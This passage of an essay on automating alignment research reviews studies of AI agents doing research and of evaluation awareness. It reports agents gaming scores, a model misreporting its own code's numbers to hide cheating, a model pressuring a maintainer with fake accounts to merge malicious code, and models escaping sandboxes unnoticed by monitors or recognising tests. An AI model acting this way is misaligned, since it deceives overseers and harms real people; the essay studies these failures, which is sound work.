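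The 35% partly reflects the design, because each run continued until the model had produced three bad rules. A bad rule was one that didn't run, contradicted an example, or made at least 80% of the same predictions as earlier rules. If all 13,500 runs ended this way, they produced 40,500 bad rules and only 9,840 good rules, fewer than one per run.

Newer models are better at finding a consistent rule. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scores 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a more recent test in the same series as one of GEAR's puzzle sets. But a high score requires only one solution that works, so it doesn't show how many different explanations the model would consider if several fitted the facts. Researchers need to consider several to avoid settling on the wrong one.

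### Research tasks for current models

More recent tests have looked at whole research tasks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. None met Epoch's standard for its employees. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings.

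The previous round, in October, used slightly older models. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that these models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of answers that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then reported the empty answers as a key finding about the models it was testing. In Duhem's terms, it attributed the failure to the main hypothesis, when the false one was the auxiliary hypothesis that the test gave the models enough room to answer.

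Reliance on first attempts may have a fairly simple remedy. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Papailiopoulos (2026) studied agents that repeatedly propose a solution, test it and use the result to choose the next one. Separate runs of the same agent often got stuck in what Papailiopoulos calls "idea basins", at very different scores, and much more computing time didn't close the gap. The remedy is to periodically split a run into several copies that keep all the files but start with an empty conversation. After a fixed period, the agent continues from the best copy.

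On 13 tasks, this raised the average score by 66.0% over a single run, and by 44.4% over the best of several separate runs that used the same amount of computing. What an agent finds depends on where its search starts, as it did for the people in Dasgupta and colleagues' experiments. The copies had the same knowledge and files as before, so at least part of the narrowness came from the conversation.

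A harder test is to find a method that people have discovered but the model hasn't seen. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a technique for training language models, then compared the results with those of a recently published technique in which a model learns from its own mistakes. The best agents achieved 15% of the published technique's improvement, using thousands of dollars of computing time. This is a poor result, but the comparison is with one successful paper, chosen after people knew it worked. A human team with the same budget and no hint might not have matched it either.

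### Can a model only rearrange what it has read?

Many people suspect that language models can only combine known ideas in new ways, because the models learn from existing text. The excess of bridges in Chen and colleagues' study, the reused ideas at Epoch and the 15% all seem to support this suspicion.

But much of human discovery is recombination too. General relativity used a geometry that Riemann had worked out for other purposes, and in Ullman and colleagues' program every new law is an arrangement of symbols it already had. The number of possible combinations is also very large. Someone who knows 1,000 methods can choose three in about 166 million ways, and most of those combinations have probably never occurred to anyone. A recombination is therefore not necessarily minor or easy to find.

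Results in mathematics also make it hard to believe that language models can produce only minor research ideas. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) presented four new mathematical results and described them as "modest in scope". Less than a year later, models at two companies refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, apparently by combining known methods. In alignment research, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, found that starting agents from human researchers' ideas didn't improve the agents' results.

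Some of the narrowness may be specific to particular generations of models. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares models in a contest to train an image classifier as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 gained most of their speed by shortening the training schedule, while the newer Fable added ideas of its own to the best existing solution.

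Chen and colleagues recorded what models typically propose at the first attempt, whereas the results in mathematics are the best of an unknown number of attempts. *Math used to be strangely hard for LLMs*, a commentary on OpenAI's results, points out that the cost of a solved problem should include the failed attempts.

A model that is usually unoriginal can still produce an important idea, but somebody has to recognise it. If only one in 1,000 of a model's ideas is good, the chance of at least one good idea among 5,000 is about 99.3%. In mathematics, a proof checker can find it, but reviewers who agree with each other only 56% of the time would probably miss it.

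People had also chosen the famous problems, including the Exponential Time Hypothesis. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) tested how well models choose research questions in political science. The newest models designed better studies than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but mostly failed to choose better questions. The evidence is mixed, though, because Hall and Myers also mention a broader analysis in which AI's ability to direct its own research has doubled every three months since December 2025 and already exceeds that of human experts.

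## What happened when AI agents did alignment research?

In 2026 Anthropic published two studies in which people chose an alignment problem and built a way to score solutions, then had Claude agents look for solutions on their own. Scoring removed the need to rely on reviewers' opinions of an idea, but it also limited the studies to problems that people already knew how to measure.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

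People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers study a small version of this problem called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model (the teacher) labels examples and a stronger model (the student) learns from those labels, including the wrong ones. If this works well, the student ends up better than the teacher.

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave this problem to nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. The main task was to judge which of two chat replies was better. The student had about eight times as many parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) as the teacher. The score was the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

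PGR = (student's accuracy with the method − teacher's accuracy) ÷ (student's accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student would be right 80% of the time if it learned from correct labels. A method that gets the student to 75% has a PGR of (75 − 60) ÷ (80 − 60) = 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a negative PGR means it is worse.

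Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents then worked for five days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 0.97. In the example above, that is the difference between 64.6% and 79.4% accuracy. The agents' work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. The agents had separate workspaces but shared findings on a forum and copied each other's code.

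The comparison favours the agents. At eight hours a day, the two researchers would have worked a total of 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. They were also adjusting known methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this let the agents tune their methods on the test set, so some of the 0.97 may come from fitting that particular set.

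A better test is whether the methods work on other tasks. The researchers applied two of them to checking solutions to mathematics and coding problems, allowing themselves to adjust settings but not to add or remove components. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, and the coding score was still twice the human baseline. The other method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on coding. It relied heavily on what the student could already do without training, and the student was much weaker at judging code.

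### One of the methods, step by step

Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods in detail.

| Method | Main idea | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency search with evolution | Find a pattern inside the student that seems to track the truth, trust labels that agree with it, then keep small random changes that make the answers more consistent | 0.93 |
| EM posterior | Estimate when the teacher is wrong and correct its labels by Bayes' rule | 0.78 |
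| Overlap density | Keep the half of the examples whose labels best fit the way the student groups similar examples | 0.75 |
| Two-phase curriculum | Train first on the labels the teacher is surest of, then on all of them | 0.68 |
| Epiplexity | Trust a label less if the student learns little from it | 0.62 |

The EM posterior method is a good example because it uses the central rule of the Bayesian account. EM, or expectation-maximisation, is a standard statistical technique that alternates between guessing hidden facts and re-estimating how reliable the evidence for them is. Here the hidden fact is whether reply A or reply B is better.

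1. **Ask the student before training it.** The program puts the question to the untrained student in several wordings and with the replies in both orders. Its average leaning towards A or B supplies the prior.
2. **Look for signs of trouble.** For each pair of replies, the program records how confident the teacher was, how strongly the student leaned, how much its leaning varied between wordings, and whether the two models agreed.
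3. **Estimate the teacher's error rates.** The program looks for error rates, depending on those four signs, that would make the teacher's actual labels most probable. It doesn't need any correct labels for this.
4. **Apply Bayes' rule.** Suppose the student's leaning gives A a prior of 0.7, but the teacher chose B. If the teacher is right 60% of the time on pairs like this, the posterior for A is 0.7 × 0.4 ÷ (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6), or about 0.61, so the program overrules the teacher. If the teacher is right 90% of the time, the posterior for A is only about 0.21.
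5. **Train and repeat.** The student learns from these probabilities, which the program first makes less extreme where it is unsure. The trained student now has better opinions than the untrained one, so the program uses them to re-estimate the error rates and recalculate the labels. It does this twice.

The researchers tried this method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system and data on which chat replies people found helpful. The improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They found that the untrained model's leanings were too weak to correct many labels. If that model's prior is close to 0.5, the posterior almost always agrees with the teacher, so the student learns from nearly the same labels as before.

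Wen and colleagues suspect the transfer failed because they asked for the model's opinion in too simple a way, using only a forced choice between A and B. They also conclude that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they were developed on, which could explain the failure too. One failed transfer isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

### How alien were the ideas?

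The agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. Wen and colleagues call most of the ideas intuitive and simple but describe a few as "alien", such as overlap density. This method scores each training example on four criteria and trains the student only on the half with the highest total scores. An example scores higher if the student's internal representation of it predicts the teacher's label, if similar examples have the same label, if there are many similar examples, and if the uncertainty about it is moderate.

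It is easy to understand each of these steps and why it might help. The combination seems unusual, particularly the preference for moderately uncertain examples. The agents justified this preference by saying that very confident examples may reflect shortcuts and very uncertain ones may be noise. So "alien" here describes a method that the researchers could understand but probably would not have thought of.

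Wen and colleagues say that all the agents' ideas are still understandable and that checking them took far less time than inventing them would have. They expect this to change if agents are rewarded only for results, and suggest training agents to keep their work readable. Anthropic warns that models' ideas could eventually become so hard to verify that they amount to an "alien science".

### Ten measurable failures

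The August study, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, gave agents a wider range of problems. Teams of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce one type of misbehaviour at a time in small open models. The ten types included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), complying with jailbreaks (harmful requests worded to get around a model's safeguards), prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document), power seeking and concealing uncertainty.

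Before each run, four other agents surveyed the literature. Each research agent then proposed a method, wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and posted the score to a shared leaderboard. A run lasted up to 48 hours. The agents couldn't copy answers from a stronger model or use the test questions, and a separate Claude model checked their code for violations before training.

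For each benchmark (a standard set of test questions), Chen and colleagues measured the share of the gap to a perfect score that a method closed. Raising a score from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap. They combined the results from three to five benchmarks using the geometric mean, which is lower than the ordinary average when progress is uneven. With two benchmarks, a method that closes 90% of the gap on one and 10% on the other gets 30%, not 50%. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark gets zero overall.

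The agents' best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The researchers then checked the results in three further ways:

- **A held-out benchmark.** The agents never saw this test. For all ten failures, the method at the top of the leaderboard beat the untrained model on it.
- **Conversations.** In Petri, an automated auditing tool, one model invents scenarios meant to provoke the misbehaviour and another rates the result. The chosen methods did better than no training for almost every failure and length of conversation.
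- **Larger models.** The methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

The conversations are the strongest of these checks on the chosen methods, because the researchers used the held-out benchmark to choose among the leading methods before running the other two checks.

Chen and colleagues also used the conversations to measure how much safer higher-scoring methods made the model. Petri's ratings run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer. For deception, the untrained model got 7.5, a method near the middle of the leaderboard got 5.4 and the winner got 5.7. For prompt injection, the corresponding ratings were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Nearly all of the improvement in safety therefore came from reaching the middle of the leaderboard. They caution that they checked only four methods for each of two failures, too few to show whether the benefit levels off.

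Whether the agents found a real remedy depended a lot on using several benchmarks. When a team used only one to try to reduce prompt injection, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two related benchmarks that the team hadn't used, the method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made things worse by 11.9% on the other. People chose the benchmarks, so their choices did a lot to determine whether the agents succeeded.

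The agents' best methods lowered instruction-following scores on all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. The methods still passed the capability check because the tests were small enough for drops of this size to fall within the margin of error. Chen and colleagues say the check can rule out a collapse but can't show that capability is unchanged. Anthropic's claim that the agents found their fixes without degrading the models' capabilities is therefore too strong.

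In both studies, agents sometimes tried to raise their scores without making a real improvement, and the researchers excluded the attempts they detected.

### Were the agents better than people?

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers. The researchers had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They could spend up to eight hours on each idea, and their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. Chen and colleagues then implemented the ideas and tested them the same way as the agents' methods.

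On all seven failures, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, in 6.4 hours on average. The agents cost about $4 an hour, and the researchers $150. But the researchers never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't improve them. This was a serious handicap because an idea that worked on three benchmarks and failed on a fourth scored zero. An agent would see that result and could fix the idea in the next round. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero.

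The agents' result is also inflated because it was the best of roughly 150 methods. Suppose 150 methods all truly close 50% of the gap, and each measurement has random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest score will be about 63% on average, even though no method is better than the others. The held-out benchmark and the conversations partly correct for this, since luck on the original benchmarks shouldn't carry over to them.

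On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, while six researchers closed 20%. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the 85% averages the best method from each of several runs, while the 20% averages the researchers' ideas. Anthropic says the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human idea.

Those two ideas were also similar. Both came from the observation that a small model may know a fact but deny it under pressure, and both trained the model to give the same answer with pressure as without it. The human idea concentrated on questions where pressure had changed the model's answer. The agent's method added pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they contained a true statement or a false one, such as that the capital of Australia is Sydney. The model learned to continue from the true statement and correct the false one, so it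 had to respond to whether the statement was true rather than contradict whatever it was shown.

Chen and colleagues suggest a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine them. The evidence supports the first two parts, but the study didn't test whether people could improve the agents' methods. Chen and colleagues don't claim that agents are better researchers than people.

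### A weaker model trains a stronger one

If AI systems become better at alignment research than people, developers may want each model to help align its successor. Chen and colleagues tried this with Claude Sonnet 5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which is slightly more capable by one broad index. The early version had received some initial training, including on alignment, but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training.

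Sonnet 5 could only write training data, and the training method was fixed. It worked on all ten failures together, and the researchers rejected any solution that made any of them significantly worse. In about 60 hours, it tried more than 50 solutions. The best one used about 2,400 examples, made from simple templates and public data, and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score in Petri's conversations. The released version of Opus 4.8, after full alignment training, closed 72%.

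This is an impressive result for so little data, but it doesn't show that 2,400 examples can replace the usual training. Sonnet 5 was working directly to improve the Petri score, so the score isn't a held-out test, and Anthropic's usual training also has to prevent failures the score doesn't cover. The researchers also didn't check whether the improvement would survive further training on other tasks.

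### What helped the agents find ideas?

The April study compared two teams of nine agents. In one, each agent started with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using tools that look inside a model or changing the weight given to different examples. Agents in the other team got no suggestions and soon settled on similar ideas, mostly forms of self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. This team made much less progress than the first, although it still reached almost three times the human PGR.

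Wen and colleagues measured the variety of ideas by sorting them into eleven families and calculating the Shannon entropy:

H = −(the sum of p × log₂ p over the families)

Here p is the share of agents working on a given family. If all nine agents work on the same family, H is 0 bits. If five work on one and four on another, H is about 0.99, and if all nine work on different ones, it is about 3.17. Variety collapsed quickly in the team without suggestions but persisted in the team with them. Each type had only one team, so chance could explain some of the difference in their results.

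In August, 30 teams that started from a human researcher's idea did no better than 30 that chose their own direction. In a further test on jailbreaks, some teams got a different human idea for each of their five agents. These teams started with 1.9 bits of variety, compared with 1.5 for teams whose agents shared one idea, but they lost this advantage within about 20 methods. By the second half of the run, variety was around 0.4 bits in every type of team, and the teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead.

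These results are compatible because the April suggestions were vague, while the August ones were complete proposals. While developing the April system, the researchers tried giving agents a list of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance, and this worked much worse than vague directions. Many of the ideas sounded sensible but failed, much as the model-written proposals did when Si and colleagues had people carry them out. The August agents also all read the same literature survey and watched the same leaderboard, which may have led them back to similar ideas. Chen and colleagues point out that their comparison doesn't show that human ideas are useless, because every team's survey was full of them.

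That literature clearly influenced the agents' proposals. On sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a variation on a published technique. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. On jailbreaks and concealing uncertainty, the agents switched to preference optimisation about halfway through, once it was doing better. Across the ten failures, variety stayed roughly level or fell slightly while scores kept rising, so convergence didn't stop progress, though this doesn't tell us whether a more varied search would have found something better.

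In two extra runs, the agents could train a model only with methods that a language model judged sufficiently surprising. On a scale from 1 to 100, the winning methods' novelty ratings rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. The human ideas were rated 36 and 41 respectively, so without the filter, the agents' winning methods were rated about as novel as the human ideas.

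| Failure | Score on the benchmarks, compared with the usual run | Behaviour in conversations, compared with the usual run |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Higher | Worse, and barely better than no training |
| Power seeking | About the same | Much safer |

For both failures, the benchmark score poorly predicted how the new method would behave in conversation. One run each is too little evidence to say whether novelty helps in general, but the power-seeking result does show that the agents were able to find a better method that their usual search had missed.

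Restricting the types of methods agents could use mattered more. For sycophancy, Chen and colleagues limited what the agents could change and recorded the best result in each run.

| What the agents could use | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Plain imitation of example answers, public data only | 6.0% |
| Plain imitation, any data they could build | 4.5% |
| Imitation plus matching the predictions of a frozen copy of the model, any data | 18.7% |
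| Any method | 26.4% |

The team of agents that could train on any data, but only by imitation, proposed the most methods and still finished last. Trying more methods couldn't make up for the lack of a better training objective. The experiment covered only one failure and one model, but the differences between teams were large.

Development work for the April study also suggests that agents benefit from finding out why an idea failed. Wen and colleagues compared their agents with an evolutionary search, which picks and varies ideas using only their scores. Suppose a good idea scores badly because the updates to the model grow out of control during training. The evolutionary search may abandon the approach. An agent can read the training log, see the problem, change a setting and try again. It can reject an auxiliary hypothesis about the settings and keep the main idea. Agents also did better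 without a fixed workflow, because they could check a doubtful assumption with a small test before running a full experiment. These findings are preliminary, since the researchers noticed them while building the system and didn't test them at full scale.

### Evidence from other groups

Researchers at the organisation Arcadia Impact also found that agents converge on the same ideas, even without a literature survey. In *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, they describe three projects in which four to six Claude agents worked for about 16 hours and submitted a couple of hundred results. In one project, the agents looked for evidence that Claude is shaping the opinions of AI safety researchers. Agents in two runs with different Claude models came up with the same unusual piece of evidence, Claude's share of the changes to a popular testing tool. Adding more agents, or a second model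 from the same company, may therefore produce fewer new ideas than expected.

In the most successful of the three projects, the score turned out to be useless. The agents had to give a model a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off) that would survive further training. Their first attempts already got the top score, so they invented harder tests and used those to improve their methods. When the researchers repeated the run, the agents did much the same. The researchers think the agents pursued the real aim because they couldn't raise the score any further. This is only one project, but it shows agents can sometimes improve a test as well as a method.

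Designing a test from scratch seems to be harder for AI agents. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) groups test design with conceptual research, separately from running experiments, and argues that AI may automate running experiments first. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied test design at Meta by asking an agent to create benchmarks that were valid but difficult for other AI agents. The table shows how Claude Opus 5, which took no part in creating the benchmarks, scored on them. Lower scores mean harder benchmarks.

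| Human direction | Benchmark | Claude Opus 5's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Chosen by the agent | 98.0 |
| One sentence | Judging replies to peer reviewers | 83.1 |
| Detailed instructions and selected sources | Judging replies to peer reviewers | 65.9 |
| One sentence | Avoiding research ideas that have already failed | 90.7 |
| Detailed instructions and selected sources | Avoiding research ideas that have already failed | 84.4 |

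Detailed direction clearly helped here, unlike in the August study. This is probably because Anthropic's agents already had a score that showed which ideas worked, while Meta's agent had to decide what was worth measuring. But the comparison between directed and undirected runs has weaknesses, because only one run had no direction, the agent chose that run's subject, and the detailed instructions came with useful source material.

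Agents had even more trouble with open-ended questions. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, the model that did so well in the August study, on the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. The model had six days and $3,000 of computing credit for each paper. The two papers' authors reviewed its work and rejected both attempts, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall.

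The agents were much better at generating hypotheses than at pursuing them. They proposed directions close to those in the original papers, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half the credit unspent. When AI reviewers pointed out flaws, the agents mostly added caveats. A second attempt at one of the papers, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, but a bigger limitation is that the test used only two papers.

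Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to research of this kind or to tasks that are hard to supervise. They add that some failures are too new or too rare for anyone to have built a benchmark, which leaves agents with no score to improve. On hard-to-supervise tasks, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues expect agents' errors to go unnoticed (*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, 2026).

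OpenAI's use of agents fits this pattern. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company hopes to have a full AI researcher by March 2028 and to use it for alignment as well. For now, people set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, and more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning makes up a minimal share of what the agents write, but that share reflects what researchers choose to delegate, so it doesn't directly measure how well the agents could plan.

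## What does each account imply for automating alignment research?

Agents have done their best alignment research when people gave them a problem and a score. A lab that wants more from them could fund more ideas, closer study of odd results, or better tests. The right choice depends on how new hypotheses arise.

| Account | What holds research back | What should help | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
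| Sampling from a hypothesis space | The model's training makes some hypotheses very improbable | Varied starting points | New proposals repeat old ones |
| Abduction | Agents overlook odd results or settle for poor explanations | Written expectations, comparison cases, time to follow up anomalies | Agents drop odd results or blame them on bugs |
| Conjecture and refutation | Few tests can safely show that an idea is false | Better and safer tests | Untested ideas pile up, or every idea passes |

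### Three bottlenecks

On the Bayesian account, a language model proposes hypotheses by drawing samples, and its training determines how probable each hypothesis is. Suppose the right hypothesis has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in response to the usual prompt, but a one-in-100 chance from one of 50 other starting points. A thousand samples from the usual prompt will include it with a probability of about 0.1%. If we spread the same thousand samples evenly over the 50 starting points, 20 will come from the one that favors the right hypothesis, and the probability rises to about 18%, even if nobody knows in advance which starting point that is. This agrees with Anthropic's April study, in which vague and varied suggestions helped the agents.

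A laboratory can also estimate when a sampler is running out of new ideas. Under the Good–Turing estimate, the probability that the next sample is new is roughly the number of ideas that have appeared exactly once, divided by the number of samples so far. If 40 ideas have appeared once among 4,000 proposals, the next proposal has about a 1% chance of being new. The estimate applies only to samples drawn in the same way, so it can't show whether the truth is among the ideas already collected. Human researchers who use the same few models may also end up with a narrower range of ideas. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) found that AI tools narrow the focus of science.

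If hypotheses come from abduction, more samples won't help an agent that hasn't noticed anything in need of explanation. People can miss anomalies too. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, describes running Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks that tempt models to cheat. The model seemed to cheat on almost none of them. The automatic grader had flagged a few runs, but what the model wrote made these look like bugs in the grader. Closer inspection showed that the grader was right and the model had misreported the numbers in its own code. The anomaly was nearly dismissed because there was a convenient explanation for it. An agent that writes down what it expects before each experiment, as the program KEKADA did, is less likely to explain away a surprise, although it still has to judge which explanation is best.

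On Popper's account, good tests are scarcer than ideas. A survey of 637 scientists in the US and UK offers some support. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, report that AI saved these scientists nearly seven hours a week on average, and that they put most of it back into research. Nearly half reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, according to Gamble's *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026), an interview with Codreanu. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI speeds up some stages, the bottleneck moves to physical experiments and validation. If a group has 100 new hypotheses a week and can test 20, doubling the supply only makes its backlog grow by 180 a week instead of 80.

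The survey is weaker evidence about what limits discovery. A backlog of untested ideas also grows if AI supplies many that aren't worth testing, and then the group needs better ideas, or a better way to choose among them, as well as more tests. The scientists also reported a tilt towards safer questions, as one would expect if sampling were the problem. And much alignment research is done on computers, where an experiment may take half an hour on one chip.

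Alignment research is instead short of tests that are both realistic and safe. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI says nobody was harmed, and it no longer leaves internet access on by default. A sealed simulation of the internet is safer, but it gives a model more signs that it is being tested.

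### A model that behaves well in every test

Suppose a model behaves well in every test. It may be well aligned, or it may behave well because it recognises the tests. Both hypotheses give good behaviour in tests a probability close to one, so Bayes' rule can't separate them. Someone who starts with a probability of 90% for the first and 10% for the second will still have those probabilities after a thousand more tests of the same kind.

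The second hypothesis requires that the model can suspect it is being tested, and current models often do. AISI tests models before their release and describes the results in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96% of runs in one such test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). This removes one reason to dismiss the second hypothesis but hardly favours it over the first, because a capable and well-aligned model would probably notice the signs of a test too.

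A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) separates the suspicion from its effect and argues that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the effect. Anthropic did look for signs of the effect inside Mythos 5.2. A judge model rated the internal evidence as strong enough to connect awareness of a test to a specific choice in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But these percentages don't show whether the choices were better or worse than those the models would otherwise have made.

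A current language model would probably think of the second hypothesis, because people have written so much about it. A person could also reach it by analogy with Volkswagen, which admitted in 2015 that software in its diesel cars recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Peirce's schema is less help here, because it starts from a surprising fact, and people who expected the training to work wouldn't be surprised by a perfect record. On Popper's account, the hypothesis has to rule something out, whether a person or a model proposed it. If its defenders say after every good result that the model must have spotted the test, the hypothesis can't be refuted, like Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. To make it testable, they have to specify which signs the model reacts to and what it would do without them.

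Researchers exposed the Volkswagen discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road, which suggests a similar experiment for AI agents. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026), working at OpenAI, compared agents' decisions in tests with similar decisions in real use. They used long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide how to respond. If the models had been behaving well because they were being tested, they should have done worse in real use, but all six did worse in the tests.

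This is an anomaly because neither of the original hypotheses predicts it. Hsu and Arnesen suggest a third, that a model's behaviour depends on what it thinks the test is measuring. The gap was largest in the models that most often stated a wrong objective. In an experiment, telling an agent the correct objective or an incorrect one shifted its performance substantially in opposite directions, while telling it that it was being evaluated made no significant difference.

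| Experiment | If the model is well aligned | If it behaves well because it recognises tests | If it follows what it thinks the test measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell it that this is a test | No change | Better, unless it already knew | Little change |
| Tell it the objective, correctly or incorrectly | Little change | Little further change | Better or worse, depending on the objective |
| Compare tests with similar real use | No gap | Worse in real use | Worse in tests if it often guesses wrong |

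In a small experiment, peralice added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark "that measures agent behaviour". Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only fell from 57% to 53%. This result need not conflict with OpenAI's, although it first seems to. It fits both the second hypothesis and the third, because the line tells the model that it is being tested and also hints at what the test is for. A control with only the words "this environment is part of a benchmark" would help to distinguish the two hypotheses. peralice calls the findings very tentative, and they come from a single task.

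Comparing tests with real use is the most informative of these experiments, but it has two weaknesses. The first is that it works best for misbehaviour that is fairly common. Suppose a well-aligned model never misbehaves and a test-recogniser misbehaves in one in 50 real decisions. After 200 real decisions without a problem, the probability that the model is a test-recogniser falls from 10% to 0.2%. If a test-recogniser misbehaves in only one in 10,000 decisions, perhaps because it misbehaves only when a rare opportunity arises, the probability falls only to 9.8%.

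The other weakness is that somebody has to notice the misbehaviour. In one AISI experiment, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what they can do, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. Reading a model's reasoning is becoming less reliable too. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, so a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

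The same uncertainty arose when AISI replayed its July incident in simulation and newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the models behaved better because of better training or because they were aware of being evaluated.

Bad behaviour is easier to interpret. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recommend counting it as important evidence of misalignment even when the model reasons that nothing is real. This is sensible, because the people in the original incident were real. In replays of Mythos 5's attack, the model often reasoned that the people were simulated and gave invalid justifications for this. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that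 attacking would harm real people. Good behaviour in a test that the model has recognised deserves much less weight.

Some hypotheses about a model will be missing from everyone's list. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) deals with them through a separate claim that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, which amounts to assigning a low probability to part of the catch-all. The claim rests partly on experience with earlier Claude models, the kind of evidence that de Canson thinks can justify such a prior. It also rests on Anthropic's own assessment of the models' alignment. That assessment is weaker evidence if models recognise it, and the report lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

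### Research that people can check and research they have to think about

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides research by how people evaluate it. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, describes three kinds:

- **Number-go-up** research aims to improve a clear quantitative measure.
- **Normal science** produces experiments, predictions and proofs that people have established ways of checking.
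- **Conceptual research** has neither experiments nor proofs to settle it, so people mostly have to think about whether it is right. Carlsmith's examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate.

Carlsmith considers much of alignment research to be normal science, which he calls empirical alignment research. He is fairly optimistic about automating it because science has a good record of evaluating such work. He is less optimistic about conceptual alignment research because people have a much weaker record of reaching agreement by thought alone.

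Carlsmith argues that automating empirical research could help even if the hardest parts of alignment are conceptual, because empirical agents could do a huge amount of work on the methods people would use to evaluate conceptual research. For example, they could test techniques in which AI systems help people find flaws, and study how a model's behaviour carries over from tasks that people can check to tasks that they can't.

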